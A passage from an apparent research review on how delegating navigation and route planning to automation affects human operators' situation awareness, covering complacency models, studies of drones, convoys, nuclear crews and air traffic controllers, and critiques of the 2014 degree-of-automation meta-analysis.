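Participants in the Georgia Tech experiment looked at the display as much with Collision Avoidance as with Waypoint, but how much they looked does not show whether they were examining a fishing boat or following a ring towards the aircraft's path.

A crowded display also leaves less time for each item. If an analyst looks at the map 80 percent of the time when it shows ten ships and 88 percent when it shows twenty, the average share of time per ship still falls from 8 percent to 4.4 percent. Agbeyibor and colleagues remark that participants looked at the display more under high task load without becoming more aware, but this is less surprising given the larger number of ships.

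An analyst who looks straight at a ring learns only its present position and size. To know whether it matters, the analyst has to compare it with the planned route, and to remember it later, the analyst usually has to have done something with it. Endsley and Kiris's participants seem to have taken in the facts without making the comparison, a problem that eye tracking would mostly have missed.

### Over-reliance, overload or sensible neglect

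Agbeyibor and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall in awareness. Participants may have relied too much on the automated pilot, or the high task load may have exceeded their capacity to classify ships and monitor the pilot at the same time. Another possibility is that participants sensibly stopped tracking facts they no longer needed.

Parasuraman and Riley classify over-reliance as a misuse of automation that can lead to failures of monitoring. On this explanation, analysts believe the automated pilot is more dependable than it is, so they check the rings too seldom. Analysts who experienced a failure of the avoidance software said in interviews that they trusted it less afterwards, which suggests that their earlier trust had been too high. But trust needs time to build, and with eight trials in a two-and-a-half-hour session, each trial lasted less than 19 minutes. Participants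 also switched behaviours between trials. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment, the effect took about 20 minutes to appear.

Overload explains why awareness might fall as task load rises, but it does not readily explain why awareness would fall further with Collision Avoidance, which gives the analyst one less task. Overload could cause a further drop only if supervising the automated pilot took more effort than steering around the rings. The workload ratings do not support this, since average mental demand was lowest with Collision Avoidance.

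Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a signal does not prove complacency, because someone with several things to watch cannot watch them all at once and will miss some events even with the best possible strategy. Researchers should call operators complacent only if they check less often than that strategy requires. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

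A simple model shows how neglect could be sensible. Suppose the analyst checks the rings every T minutes and each check costs c seconds of work on the ships. The automated pilot fails λ times per minute, and each minute of delay in noticing a failure does as much harm as losing d seconds of work. A failure will go unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average, so the total cost per minute is

c/T + λdT/2

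which is lowest when

T = √(2c / (λd))

If a check takes 3 seconds, the pilot fails once an hour and each minute of delay in noticing a failure does as much harm as losing 600 seconds, the best interval between checks is about 46 seconds. If the ships are so urgent under high task load that the same check does as much harm as losing 12 seconds in a quiet period, the best interval doubles to 93 seconds. The average delay in noticing a failure then rises from 23 to 46 seconds, in which an aircraft flying at 180 km/h covers 2.3 km. Even an analyst who checks at the best interval therefore knows less about the rings when busy and will sometimes fly into one.

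Skipping a check is much riskier when the analyst steers by waypoint, because the aircraft will enter any ring in its path rather than only those the software fails to avoid. The best interval between checks is therefore shorter, so sensible neglect can explain why awareness depends on delegation as well as task load.

The formula also gives a version of the automation conundrum described in Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation*. The more automation a system has and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to know what is going on and be able to take over. In the model, a pilot that fails a quarter as often is worth checking half as often, so operators could check less without any misplaced trust.

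In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson built a more detailed model of the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. When they applied it to data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation used a costlier monitoring strategy than others. But that group's monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson consider inconsistent with complacency. Unlike the formula above, their model also gave the same best strategy whatever the automation's reliability. Whether an operator counts as complacent can therefore depend on how the researcher models the costs.

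### An experiment to separate the explanations

The explanations lead to different predictions about the ships the analyst still has to classify and about what would lead the analyst to check the rings more often.

| Explanation | Knowledge of the ships when navigation is delegated under high load | Effect of telling analysts the true failure rate | Effect of a larger penalty for damage |
|---|---|---|---|
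| Over-reliance | Stays the same or improves | They check the rings more | Small, because they expect no damage |
| Overload | Falls, along with knowledge of the rings | Small, because they have no attention to spare | Small, or knowledge of the ships falls further |
| Sensible neglect | Improves | Small, because they already had a fair idea of it | They check the rings more and the ships less |

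A study could test these predictions by having every participant fly with Waypoint and with Collision Avoidance at both levels of task load. All trials should be the same length, because attention declines with time on task and the original missions took longer with Collision Avoidance. The simulation would pause at random moments, and participants would answer equal numbers of questions about the rings and the ships. Every trial would draw its questions from the same list.

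The researchers would divide participants into four groups. Only half of the participants would learn how often the avoidance software fails. Within each half, some would lose a small part of their payment for damage and others a large part. Everyone would also estimate the software's failure rate, because over-reliance implies that these estimates are too low. Only answers from before the software first failed for a participant would count, since people learn to check after a failure.

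With twelve questions about the rings in each trial, the experiment would need about 55 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point interaction between delegation and task load. This assumes pass rates of about 0.7, independent answers and the same effect for everyone. If true pass rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.10, the experiment would need about 88 people, 22 in each group, to detect a 10-point effect of the information or the penalty in the high-load trial with Collision Avoidance.

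An eye tracker that recorded looks at individual rings would help explain any remaining fall in awareness. If analysts using Collision Avoidance looked at the rings as often as those using Waypoint but still could not predict where a ring would cross the route, passive processing would be a better explanation than a shift of attention to the ships.

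## Other experiments with delegated navigation and route planning

If delegating navigation lowers awareness mainly when operators are busy, experiments with other vehicles should show the same pattern. A proper test needs at least two degrees of automation, two levels of task load and the same awareness measure in every combination. Most experiments on automated routing vary only the automation, so they can show whether delegation changes what operators know, but not whether the change depends on load. Two experiments in which software planned the route had different results even on whether delegation changes what operators know.

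### Two experiments with automated route planning

RoboLeader, software from the US Army Research Laboratory, manages a team of robots so that an operator does not have to deal with each one separately. *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013) tested it with 30 people in a simulated convoy. Each participant commanded a crewed vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle ahead of it and an unmanned aircraft. Participants had to keep the vehicles the right distance apart and change the route in response to fires, blocked roads and intelligence reports. They also searched camera views for armed people and vehicles.

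Every participant completed one mission at each of three levels of automation. In the manual condition, participants did all the work themselves. In the semi-autonomous condition, RoboLeader kept the vehicles apart. In the fully autonomous condition, it also proposed route changes but made them only after the participant approved, an arrangement known as management by consent.

Participants answered five freeze probes per mission, one at each pause.

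| Measure | Manual | RoboLeader keeps spacing | RoboLeader also plans routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Targets detected | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| NASA-TLX workload | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |

The last two columns isolate the effect of route planning. Delegating it to RoboLeader reduced workload by almost eight points (p = 0.004) but did not improve target detection, which had already risen when RoboLeader took over spacing. The difference in awareness amounts to one more correct answer out of 150. Awareness did not differ significantly across the three conditions (p = 0.43), although Wright and colleagues write in their discussion that RoboLeader improved it.

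Participants looked at the map for 37 percent of the mission in the manual condition, 19 percent when RoboLeader kept the convoy's spacing, and 18 percent when it also planned routes. They spent much of the saved time looking at the central forward camera view. Their situation awareness may have held up because they still had to plan or approve every route change, which gave them a reason to know where the convoy was going.

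RoboLeader's effect varied with participants' spatial orientation, the ability to imagine facing another way. Wright and colleagues split participants by their score on a test of this ability. In the manual condition, the higher-scoring half answered 84.0 percent of the awareness questions correctly and the lower-scoring half 57.4 percent. With RoboLeader's help, the lower-scoring half nearly caught up, while the higher-scoring half did not improve. Delegating map-based work may free the most attention for people who find maps difficult. In target detection, the higher-scoring half did best when RoboLeader handled only the spacing and did worse when it also planned routes.

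However, the result for awareness is tentative. A second spatial test, comparing rotated cubes, showed no such pattern (p = 0.67), nor did gaming experience (p = 0.098). If none of the three characteristics were related to awareness and the statistical tests were independent, the chance of at least one p value as low as the 0.028 for spatial orientation would be about 8 percent.

The awareness scores are also imprecise because each mission had only five questions. Wright and colleagues list standard deviations of 3.4 to 3.9 percentage points for awareness, but five right-or-wrong answers per person should produce a standard deviation of about 20. The listed figures are probably standard errors, since 20 divided by the square root of 30 is 3.7. If so, the true effect of delegating route planning could range from a fall of about nine points to a rise of about ten. The questions also came at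 fixed times, after three minutes and then every four, so participants could prepare for them. The number and type of threats were the same in every mission, so the experiment did not test how a higher task load would change the results.

Awareness did fall in an experiment on planning routes for astronauts. Marquez and Cummings (2008), in *Design and Evaluation of Path Planning Decision Support for Planetary Surface Exploration*, asked 27 people to plan walks on a map of the Moon near the Apollo 14 landing site. A route had to avoid obstacles, pass through a designated area and cost as little as possible, where the cost depended on the lighting. The harder of two cost formulas was

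cost = (cos 2θ + 2)(cos 2φ + 2)

where θ is the angle between the direction of the sun and the direction of travel, and φ is the sun's elevation minus the slope of the ground. Walking straight towards the sun makes the first factor 3, while walking at right angles to it makes the factor 1. The easier formula used only the second factor.

In the first two trials, participants chose every waypoint and the software calculated the route's cost. In the last two, they chose one waypoint in the designated area and the software drew the lowest-cost path from the start through that waypoint to the goal. They could modify the route in either case. Routes that participants drew themselves had costs 4.9 percent above the minimum with the easier formula and 15.5 percent above it with the harder one. With automatic paths, the excess was about 0.2 percent for both formulas, and participants finished sooner.

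After each trial, participants answered one question about what was on the display and one about how the cost worked. They averaged 3.19 correct answers out of 4 after drawing their own routes and 2.33 after using automatic paths (p = 0.001). The number of people with at least three correct answers fell from 22 to 11.

These participants had no other task, so a shift of attention to other work cannot explain the fall. The explanation Endsley and Kiris proposed, the difference between acting and watching, fits better. When participants drew their own routes, they spent 42 to 50 percent of their time moving, adding and deleting waypoints, and the software updated the cost after each change. With automatic paths they did much less of this and tended to request a new path instead, so they had less practice with questions such as how the cost would change if the sun moved.

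The main weakness is that automatic paths always came last. Marquez and Cummings chose this order because a pilot study suggested that using automatic paths first would influence how people planned their own. Practice should have helped in the later trials, so a lack of practice cannot explain the lower scores, but tiredness could. Participants also answered different questions after each trial, so the questions about automatic paths may have been harder. They spent an average of about 80 seconds less on each problem when the software drew the path, so they may have had less time to learn about it.

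The convoy experiment tested participants' knowledge of a mission in progress, while the Moon experiment tested their knowledge of a fixed planning problem that the software had partly solved for them. Neither experiment reproduces the surveillance analyst's situation, in which the automated pilot avoids moving threats without requesting approval and the analyst has other urgent work.

### Automated scheduling and weapons

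*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that varied both the degree of automation and the task load. Twelve people each supervised four simulated unmanned aircraft that were attacking ground targets. Each participant completed two 30-minute missions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. These events included new targets, new threat areas and system failures that forced an aircraft to return to base.

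Each participant used only one of four levels of automation. The "manual" level showed the schedule as a table, and the "passive" level showed it as a timeline. The "active" level also marked periods when the participant was likely to be overloaded and suggested ways to reduce the workload. At the "super active" level, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the participant stopped it within 30 seconds.

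In every condition, the aircraft flew themselves along their planned routes and participants had to redirect them around new threats. The experiment therefore compares ways of automating the schedule and the weapons, not different amounts of delegated navigation.

The researchers originally measured awareness with 12 questions per mission, sent through a chat window while the displays stayed visible. One question was which aircraft would arrive at their next navigation point by a given time. But the scores did not agree with a second measure, an observer-based rating, so Mitchell and colleagues dropped the questions and kept the rating. It had four components:

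- how often an aircraft took repeated hits in a threat area without the participant intervening
- how long aircraft waited at targets because the participant had lost awareness
- how many targets the participant missed for the same reason
- what share of the required changes of plan the participant completed

These are mostly measures of performance, so using the rating risks the circular argument described earlier. The disagreement between the two measures could equally have been a reason to distrust the rating.

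By this rating, awareness was lower with 13 events than with 7 (p = 0.002). The level of automation had no significant effect overall (p = 0.11) and did not interact significantly with task load. But only three people used each level, so the experiment could have detected only a very large interaction. For two levels to differ significantly in how much awareness fell under high load, the difference would have to be about 1.9 times the standard deviation between people, even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

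Under high load, ratings were lowest at the active level and highest at the super active level (p = 0.034 for the difference), so awareness did not simply fall as automation increased. Mitchell and colleagues think the periods marked on the active display tempted participants to fix problems far in the future and neglect what the aircraft were doing at the time. Many participants at the passive and active levels watched the timeline, neglected the map and sent aircraft straight through threat areas. Participants at the super active level did not need the timeline for arming and firing, so they had more time to look at the map. They were rated higher on comprehension but not on projection. The review by Chen and colleagues describes the same pattern in a four-aircraft experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, probably this one.

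Overloaded participants sometimes neglected a whole aircraft. One participant left an aircraft circling for more than seven minutes, and it missed its three remaining targets, while two of the other aircraft stayed close to their best routes. The Georgia Tech analyst has only one aircraft, so cannot neglect one to reduce the load, but could similarly stop monitoring the automated pilot and keep up with the ships.

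Mitchell and colleagues also attribute 63 percent of the time that aircraft spent waiting for the operator under low load, and 72 percent under high load, to a loss of awareness. They counted a delay as a loss of awareness whenever the operator was neither dealing with the waiting aircraft nor about to turn to it after finishing with another. But an operator with too much to do may have knowingly left some aircraft waiting.

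*Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* (Pei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which automation chose and loaded ammunition. Thirty people looked for enemy vehicles and fired at them during simulator drives of about 15 minutes. The simulation stopped at a random moment for a SAGAT questionnaire.

Pei and colleagues contradict themselves about the result. In the abstract, they report that awareness was lower with high automation, but in the conclusion they write that it rose with the system's intelligence. The average SAGAT score was 73.25 with low automation and 83.33 with high automation, a difference they report was not significant. Self-ratings on SART were practically identical, at 19.225 and 19.2.

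The claim that awareness fell seems to be based on the eye-tracking data. With high automation, participants' eyelids opened less and their pupils were smaller, which Pei and colleagues interpret as a sign of relaxed attention. Yet when they compare audiovisual warnings with visual-only or auditory-only ones, they treat a smaller eyelid opening as a sign of better awareness. Because they interpret eyelid opening in opposite ways, it does not justify setting aside the probe scores.

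The sample behind the scores may also have been much smaller than 30. When beginners were compared with skilled operators on accuracy in operating the vehicle, the reported result (t = −1.936, p = 0.125) matches a t-test on six observations. If the automation comparison used a similarly small sample, a ten-point difference in SAGAT scores could easily be due to chance.

In a separate comparison, Pei and colleagues varied task load by changing how often the vehicle's instruments showed an abnormal reading that the participant had to clear. SAGAT scores were 70.5 with one abnormal reading a minute, 81.25 with one every five minutes and 76 with none. They did not combine these loads with the two degrees of automation, so the experiment did not test whether the effect of automation depends on task load.

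### Remote supervision of drones and ships

A remote operator responsible for several vehicles usually has to delegate navigation, because steering each one would take too much attention. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad et al., 2016) tested how many aircraft five experienced operators could supervise in a laboratory that resembled a military control room, and measured how quickly they noticed problems. Detection times reveal less about what an operator knows than probe questions do, but they matter directly if the operator may have to take over.

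The operators first supervised five aircraft with a paper checklist, viewing the data for one aircraft at a time. Checking an aircraft took five minutes, and operators took an average of three minutes to notice that an aircraft had left its planned route. An aircraft flying at 180 km/h covers 9 km in that time. The researchers then displayed the data for all the aircraft together and added warnings for abnormal values. With this display, operators noticed most technical faults within about five seconds, and they were just as fast with ten aircraft. But they were no quicker to notice that an aircraft had left its route.

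A display can therefore keep operators well informed about one part of a delegated job but not another. Porat and colleagues conclude that an experienced operator can supervise up to 15 aircraft efficiently with moderate automation. But in tests with more than ten aircraft, they removed the location data and had operators monitor only technical health, so the limit of 15 may be too high for operators who also have to check where the aircraft are going. The same five people took part in every stage, with at least a month between stages, so practice may also have contributed to the improvement.

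Shipping companies are now increasing the number of vessels per operator. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes a Kongsberg Maritime and Wilhelmsen project that received approval in July 2025 to operate one vessel from shore, and in October 2025 for two vessels per operator. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) discusses a proposal for one person to supervise up to six ships in quiet open water, spending about ten minutes on each every hour. That would leave no spare time, and an operator might go 50 minutes without looking at a given ship. According to the review, current interfaces make it difficult to monitor even one unmanned vessel.

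Recent studies of remote supervision often measure awareness without probe questions. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a sea trial in which five people overrode a real autonomous vessel. The researchers asked them to imagine being responsible for ten ferries and interviewed them about awareness, workload and trust. Interviews can show what operators want to see on a display, but not whether they know where the ferries are. Wang and colleagues relied on self-ratings in their study of automated cars and drones.

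*FleetScape* (2026) has a stronger design for measuring awareness. It describes a mixed-reality model of a landscape that lets a pilot supervise a fleet of drones. Pilots answered SAGAT questions on perception, comprehension and projection at three points: during normal autonomous flight, during a GPS error, and when a GPS error coincided with drones returning to the landing pad. Comparing these points could show how awareness changes as supervision becomes more demanding. It could not separate the effect of task load from the effect of the failure, because a GPS error gives pilots more to do and also makes the drones' positions harder to know. It also would not show whether pilots who had delegated less would have coped better.

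### Which experiments cross task load with automation

The table below covers the four experiments that compared degrees of automation.

| Study and vehicle | What was delegated | Task load | Awareness measure | Awareness with more automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues: convoy of three vehicles | Spacing, then route planning with approval | Same in every mission | Freeze probes | No clear change on average; higher for people with weaker spatial orientation |
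| Marquez and Cummings: astronaut on foot | Route planning | Easier or harder cost formula | Post-trial questions | Lower |
| Mitchell and colleagues: four unmanned aircraft | Scheduling support, then arming and firing | 7 or 13 changes of plan | Ratings based largely on performance | No clear overall change; under high load, lowest at the active level and highest at the super active level |
| Pei and colleagues: armoured vehicle | Choosing and loading ammunition | Varied in a separate comparison | Freeze probes (SAGAT) | Higher, but not significantly |

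Of the four experiments, only the MIT one varied both task load and degree of automation and reported awareness for each combination. It did not vary how much of the navigation was automated, and its researchers discarded the probe scores. Marquez and Cummings had every participant use both cost formulas at both degrees of automation, but their awareness results combine the two formulas. Using a harder formula is also different from having more to do at once.

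So none of the four tests whether delegating navigation lowers probe scores more under high task load. The Georgia Tech experiment does combine delegation with high task load, but its questions may have differed between conditions. The RoboLeader simulation has a route planner and freeze probes, so researchers could run this test there by adding missions with more threats and route changes and drawing the questions for every mission from the same list.

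## Whether more automation lowers awareness in general

Experiments on navigation and route planning have produced conflicting results on whether delegation lowers awareness. Many human factors researchers nevertheless argue that automating any task to a higher degree improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but lowers situation awareness, so people cope worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, and Wickens (2021) compares automation to a tree in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*.

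If more automation generally lowers awareness, researchers should expect a fall like the one in the Georgia Tech simulator, and the weaknesses of that single experiment matter less. Johnson (2025), in a conference paper on human-centred industry, calls the trade-offs clear. The main support for this view is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey, which covered 18 studies.

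### How the 2014 meta-analysis combined its studies

Onnasch and colleagues searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards and asked colleagues for unpublished reports. They included a study if it compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure. Within each study, they ranked manual work as 0 and ranked automation higher if it did more at a given stage of the task, took over a later stage, or covered more stages.

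Few of the studies reported effect sizes, so the researchers reduced the results to rank orders as well. Two conditions received different ranks on an outcome only if they differed significantly, and otherwise they tied. The researchers then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings, for each study. With tied ranks, the usual formula is:

τ = (C − D) / √(A × B)

C is the number of pairs of conditions in which the outcome rises with automation, and D is the number in which it falls. A is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and B is the number that differ in outcome. Suppose a study compares three degrees of automation and awareness is significantly lower only at the highest. Awareness falls in two of the three pairs and is tied in the third, so τ = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2), or −0.82.

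Finally, the researchers averaged tau across studies and tested whether the average differed from zero in the predicted direction. The p values below are calculated from their published t statistics.

| Outcome as automation increases | Studies | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Manual performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
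| Performance on other tasks while the automation works | 8 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.11 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

The benefit to routine performance is well supported. The evidence on workload is weaker than reported, because the paper's p value is 0.056 but its t statistic of −1.28 implies about 0.11.

Awareness fell with more automation in five studies, did not change in four and rose in two. Endsley's two experiments that compared acting with watching had opposite results, with a tau of −0.84 for the car navigation task and 0.60 for the later control task. A two-tailed test, which allows for the possibility that automation raises awareness, would give a p value of about 0.10. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average is about −0.66 to 0.07. Onnasch and colleagues advise caution about this result because so few studies contributed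 to it.

Tau also measures how consistently awareness changed, but not by how much. A study with two conditions scores −1 if awareness fell by a small but statistically significant amount, and 0 if it fell by a large amount that was not statistically significant. A designer therefore cannot use the average of −0.29 to estimate how many more probe questions an operator would get wrong.

Some of the evidence for lower awareness came from counting errors, such as following wrong advice from the automation or overlooking an event it had missed, rather than from asking operators questions. These errors matter in their own right, but an operator may make them for other reasons, such as trusting the software too much to check it. Treating them as evidence of lost awareness also risks a circular argument.

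### The step from analysis to decision

Onnasch and colleagues looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger. The clearest was a shift from automation that helps people assess a situation to automation that chooses or carries out an action. In the six studies that included both kinds, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a failure. They attribute this to the difference between acting and watching, which also makes people remember words better when they have produced them than when they have only read them.

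By this account, a display that marks enemy rings should do little harm, but software that decides how to steer around them should leave the analyst much less ready for a failure. However, according to the paper's table of individual results, only two of the six studies measured manual performance after a failure, with taus of −0.82 and −1, and Onnasch and Manzey had worked on both. The boundary is plausible, but other laboratories would need to test it.

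The awareness results do not show the same boundary. Three of the six studies measured awareness, and their average tau was −0.24, slightly weaker than the average for all eleven.

The meta-analysis also gives little support to the idea that automation lowers awareness mainly when operators have other things to do. The average tau was −0.29 in the three awareness studies with a single task and −0.30 in the eight with several tasks. Three studies are too few to be conclusive, especially as one of them found a rise in awareness. The meta-analysis also did not examine the effect of high task load, which is different from having several tasks.

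### The experiment with nuclear operators

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 studies tested anyone but students. One of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Three of the four measured awareness, and none of those three found a significant effect.

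These null results are weak evidence that more automation doesn't lower experts' awareness. One of the three studies had six participants and another had three people at each level of automation, so both could easily have missed a real effect. Without the three studies, the average tau for awareness would be −0.40 instead of −0.29, but it would come almost entirely from students doing tasks they had learned within hours.

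Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested whether more automation lowers awareness, using licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Eight crews of three worked through procedures once without automation and once at each of three degrees of automation, which differed in how many of the steps software could carry out for them.

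In every scenario, the crew tested the plant's pressure relief system and one relief valve stuck open. The software could not continue because the next step required the valve to be closed. The crew had to notice the problem and shut a second valve to block the leak. Later, a disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown made the stuck valve a problem again, and the crew had to block it again.

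Jamieson and Skraaning found that awareness rose as automation increased, with no effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure. Their awareness result has a tau of 1. Adding it to the eleven studies in the meta-analysis would weaken the average to −0.19, with a one-tailed p value of about 0.17. Since one experiment can change the average this much, the general claim that more automation lowers awareness was not very secure to begin with.

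### Where the two sides part

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means "degree of automation") that the experiment could not support such a strong conclusion. Their main objection is that the automation kept working when a valve failed. The lumberjack effect concerns automation that stops working or gives wrong advice, whereas working automation may well help people deal with a broken valve.

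This objection is a fair reason not to treat the experiment as a complete test, but it draws too sharp a distinction. From the crew's point of view, the software stopped and left them to solve the problem, which is a common way for automation to fail. The experiment shows how people respond when automation visibly gets stuck, but not how they respond when it keeps going and is wrong, which is closer to the unannounced failures in the Georgia Tech simulator.

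Laboratory failures can also be unrealistic because participants cannot discover why they happen, as in the simulated air traffic and submarine-tracking tasks used by Shayne Loft's group in Australia. Experienced operators often learn the circumstances in which their equipment is unreliable, so they can watch it more closely then.

The disagreement about awareness is more serious, because the two sides measured different things. After each scenario, the nuclear operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and Jamieson and Skraaning scored the ratings by how closely they matched experts' judgements. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The ratings may also reflect general knowledge of the plant. The equivalent in the surveillance aircraft would be to ask the analyst whether enemy rings are important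 in order to find out whether the analyst knows where they are.

Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the meta-analysis was also liberal in what it counted as awareness. It did accept indirect evidence, but this weakens the meta-analysis and does not make their own ratings a better measure. The rise in awareness is also less certain than it may appear. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, give a p value of 0.05 for the differences among the four conditions, and the degrees of freedom imply that they analysed about 22 individuals rather than eight crews. People in the same crew share information, so their scores are not independent and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

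The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave this too little weight. Like any self-rating, these reports can't establish that awareness fell, but the score they contradict is itself questionable. The operators may have sensed a real problem or disliked unfamiliar software.

Two further objections are that the experiment did not measure routine performance and that it was small. Without that measure, it could not show whether automation brought a benefit to weigh against any drawback. With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' difference scores. In their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning keep their sceptical conclusion. They added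 equivalent data from two more scenarios and again found no effect of automation on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). The added data answer the objection about size reasonably well, but not the one about what kind of failure occurred.

Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether researchers can rank real systems by degree of automation. In an earlier nuclear study, they tried to check experts' classifications of six scenarios by measuring what the plant's automatic devices did, how long they were active and how often operators took over from them manually. Almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula. They also cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had defined levels of automation for their pilots. Several airlines abandoned the levels after finding that pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other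 functions in ways that do not form a single scale.

The rules in the meta-analysis avoid this problem only when one system does everything the other does and more. For example, they could not be used to rank the Georgia Tech behaviours Search Optimization and Collision Avoidance. A designer choosing between these two needs to know which of the analyst's decisions each one takes over, and the lumberjack effect yields no prediction about that choice.

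The two sides are closer on expertise and realism than the titles of their papers suggest. Wickens and colleagues accept that the lack of studies with real operators was an obvious drawback of the meta-analysis, and that the question of complex work remains open. For the surveillance aircraft, though, students may be a better guide than nuclear crews, because a newly recruited analyst would have far less knowledge to fall back on than a licensed operator.

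### Air traffic controllers with more traffic and more automation

An air traffic experiment that was not among the 18 studies is directly relevant to both realism and task load. Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, tested sixteen certified controllers on operational equipment at a US Federal Aviation Administration centre. The controllers handled light and heavy traffic with each of three kinds of support: paper strips with flight details, electronic strips that indicated conflicts between aircraft, and a tool that predicted conflicts and let them try out a solution before using it.

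Each controller worked both as the radar controller, who directs the aircraft, and as the data controller, who plans ahead and helps the radar controller. Willems and Heiney measured awareness with SAGAT, the controllers' own ratings, an expert observer's judgement and a new computer-based set of probe questions.

In their abstract, they report that more traffic and more automation each lowered awareness and raised workload. When the expert observers saw a difference in performance, controllers did better with lighter traffic and more automation. With more automation, then, professional controllers doing realistic work performed better but had lower awareness, which is part of the trade-off that Jamieson and Skraaning did not find. However, their workload rose, while the lumberjack effect predicts that more automation lowers it.

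The detailed results in the executive summary are more mixed. Awareness was lower with limited automation than with either full automation or none, so it did not fall steadily as automation increased. But the objective measures, and controllers' ratings of their awareness of potential conflicts, were lower with full automation and under heavy traffic.

Willems and Heiney's explanation resembles the argument about the surveillance analyst. More automation drew the data controller's attention from the radar display to the planning tool, which left the radar controller with less help. The tool's benefits made up for this in light traffic but not in heavy traffic. Awareness of the traffic would then suffer most when automation and task load were both high, even though the tool only gave advice.

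This result is the closest match to the Georgia Tech pattern among experiments with professionals, but it does not strongly confirm it. The SAGAT questions covered at least nine kinds of knowledge, including aircraft positions, headings and separation. Traffic, automation and position could each affect each kind of knowledge, alone or in combination. That makes seven possible effects per kind and at least 63 tests, of which about three would be significant by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold. The controllers had also never seen the planning tool before the study. Unfamiliarity could have raised their workload and drawn their attention away from the radar, and both problems might fade with practice.

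### What drivers do with their free attention

Driving research suggests why studies of automation and awareness disagree so often. In *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), De Winter and others pooled studies of two kinds of automation. Adaptive cruise control controls a car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver steers. Highly automated driving also handles the steering.

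Drivers' awareness rose or fell depending on how they used the attention that automation freed. With both cruise control and highly automated driving, awareness was worse than in manual driving when drivers took up unrelated tasks. De Winter and others consider the two markedly different because highly automated driving lets drivers turn to something else, while drivers using cruise control still have to steer and so must keep watching the road. The amount of automation therefore matters partly because it determines how much of the original task people can ignore.

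In their meta-analysis *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on partial automation as mixed. Some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road, but others did not. Workload was similar to that of manual driving in some studies and at an unsuitable level in others.

Unlike a driver with a phone, a surveillance analyst who turns to classifying ships when the automated pilot takes over is still looking at the map that shows the enemy rings. Without changing the degree of automation, an experiment could record which ship the analyst was working on at each pause and test whether the analyst's knowledge of the rings is better when that ship is close to one.

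## Mission efficiency and how it trades against awareness

If delegating navigation lowers awareness, a commander may still accept the loss because missions go better in other ways. Mission efficiency is how little time and how few resources a crew needs to complete a mission. In the Georgia Tech simulator, it mainly means how long the mission takes.

Researchers often confuse three trade-offs that a commander should distinguish. A detour around an enemy ring prevents damage but takes time. The lumberjack effect, if it is real, trades awareness for better routine performance. A commander may also accept somewhat lower average performance to get consistently tolerable results rather than risk some missions ending badly.

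### A single score for damage and time

Agbeyibor and colleagues combined damage and duration into one score for each trial:

score = 1 − ½(D/Dmax + T/Tmax)

D is the damage in the trial, T is its duration, and Dmax and Tmax are the highest values any participant recorded. A trial with the most damage and the longest duration would score 0, and the score approaches 1 as damage and duration approach zero. Weighting damage and duration equally, Agbeyibor and colleagues concluded that the safety benefit of Collision Avoidance outweighed the extra time. The score does not include awareness, so a high score does not show that the analyst could have taken over.

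Agbeyibor and colleagues also suggest that the right balance between safety and duration depends on whether the aircraft carries people. Safety comes first when it does, but duration may sometimes matter more when it doesn't. The balance chosen can strongly affect the scores. As an invented example, suppose missions with Waypoint average 0.30 of the maximum damage and 0.60 of the maximum time, while missions with Collision Avoidance average 0.05 and 0.72. With equal weights, Waypoint scores 0.55 and Collision Avoidance scores 0.615.

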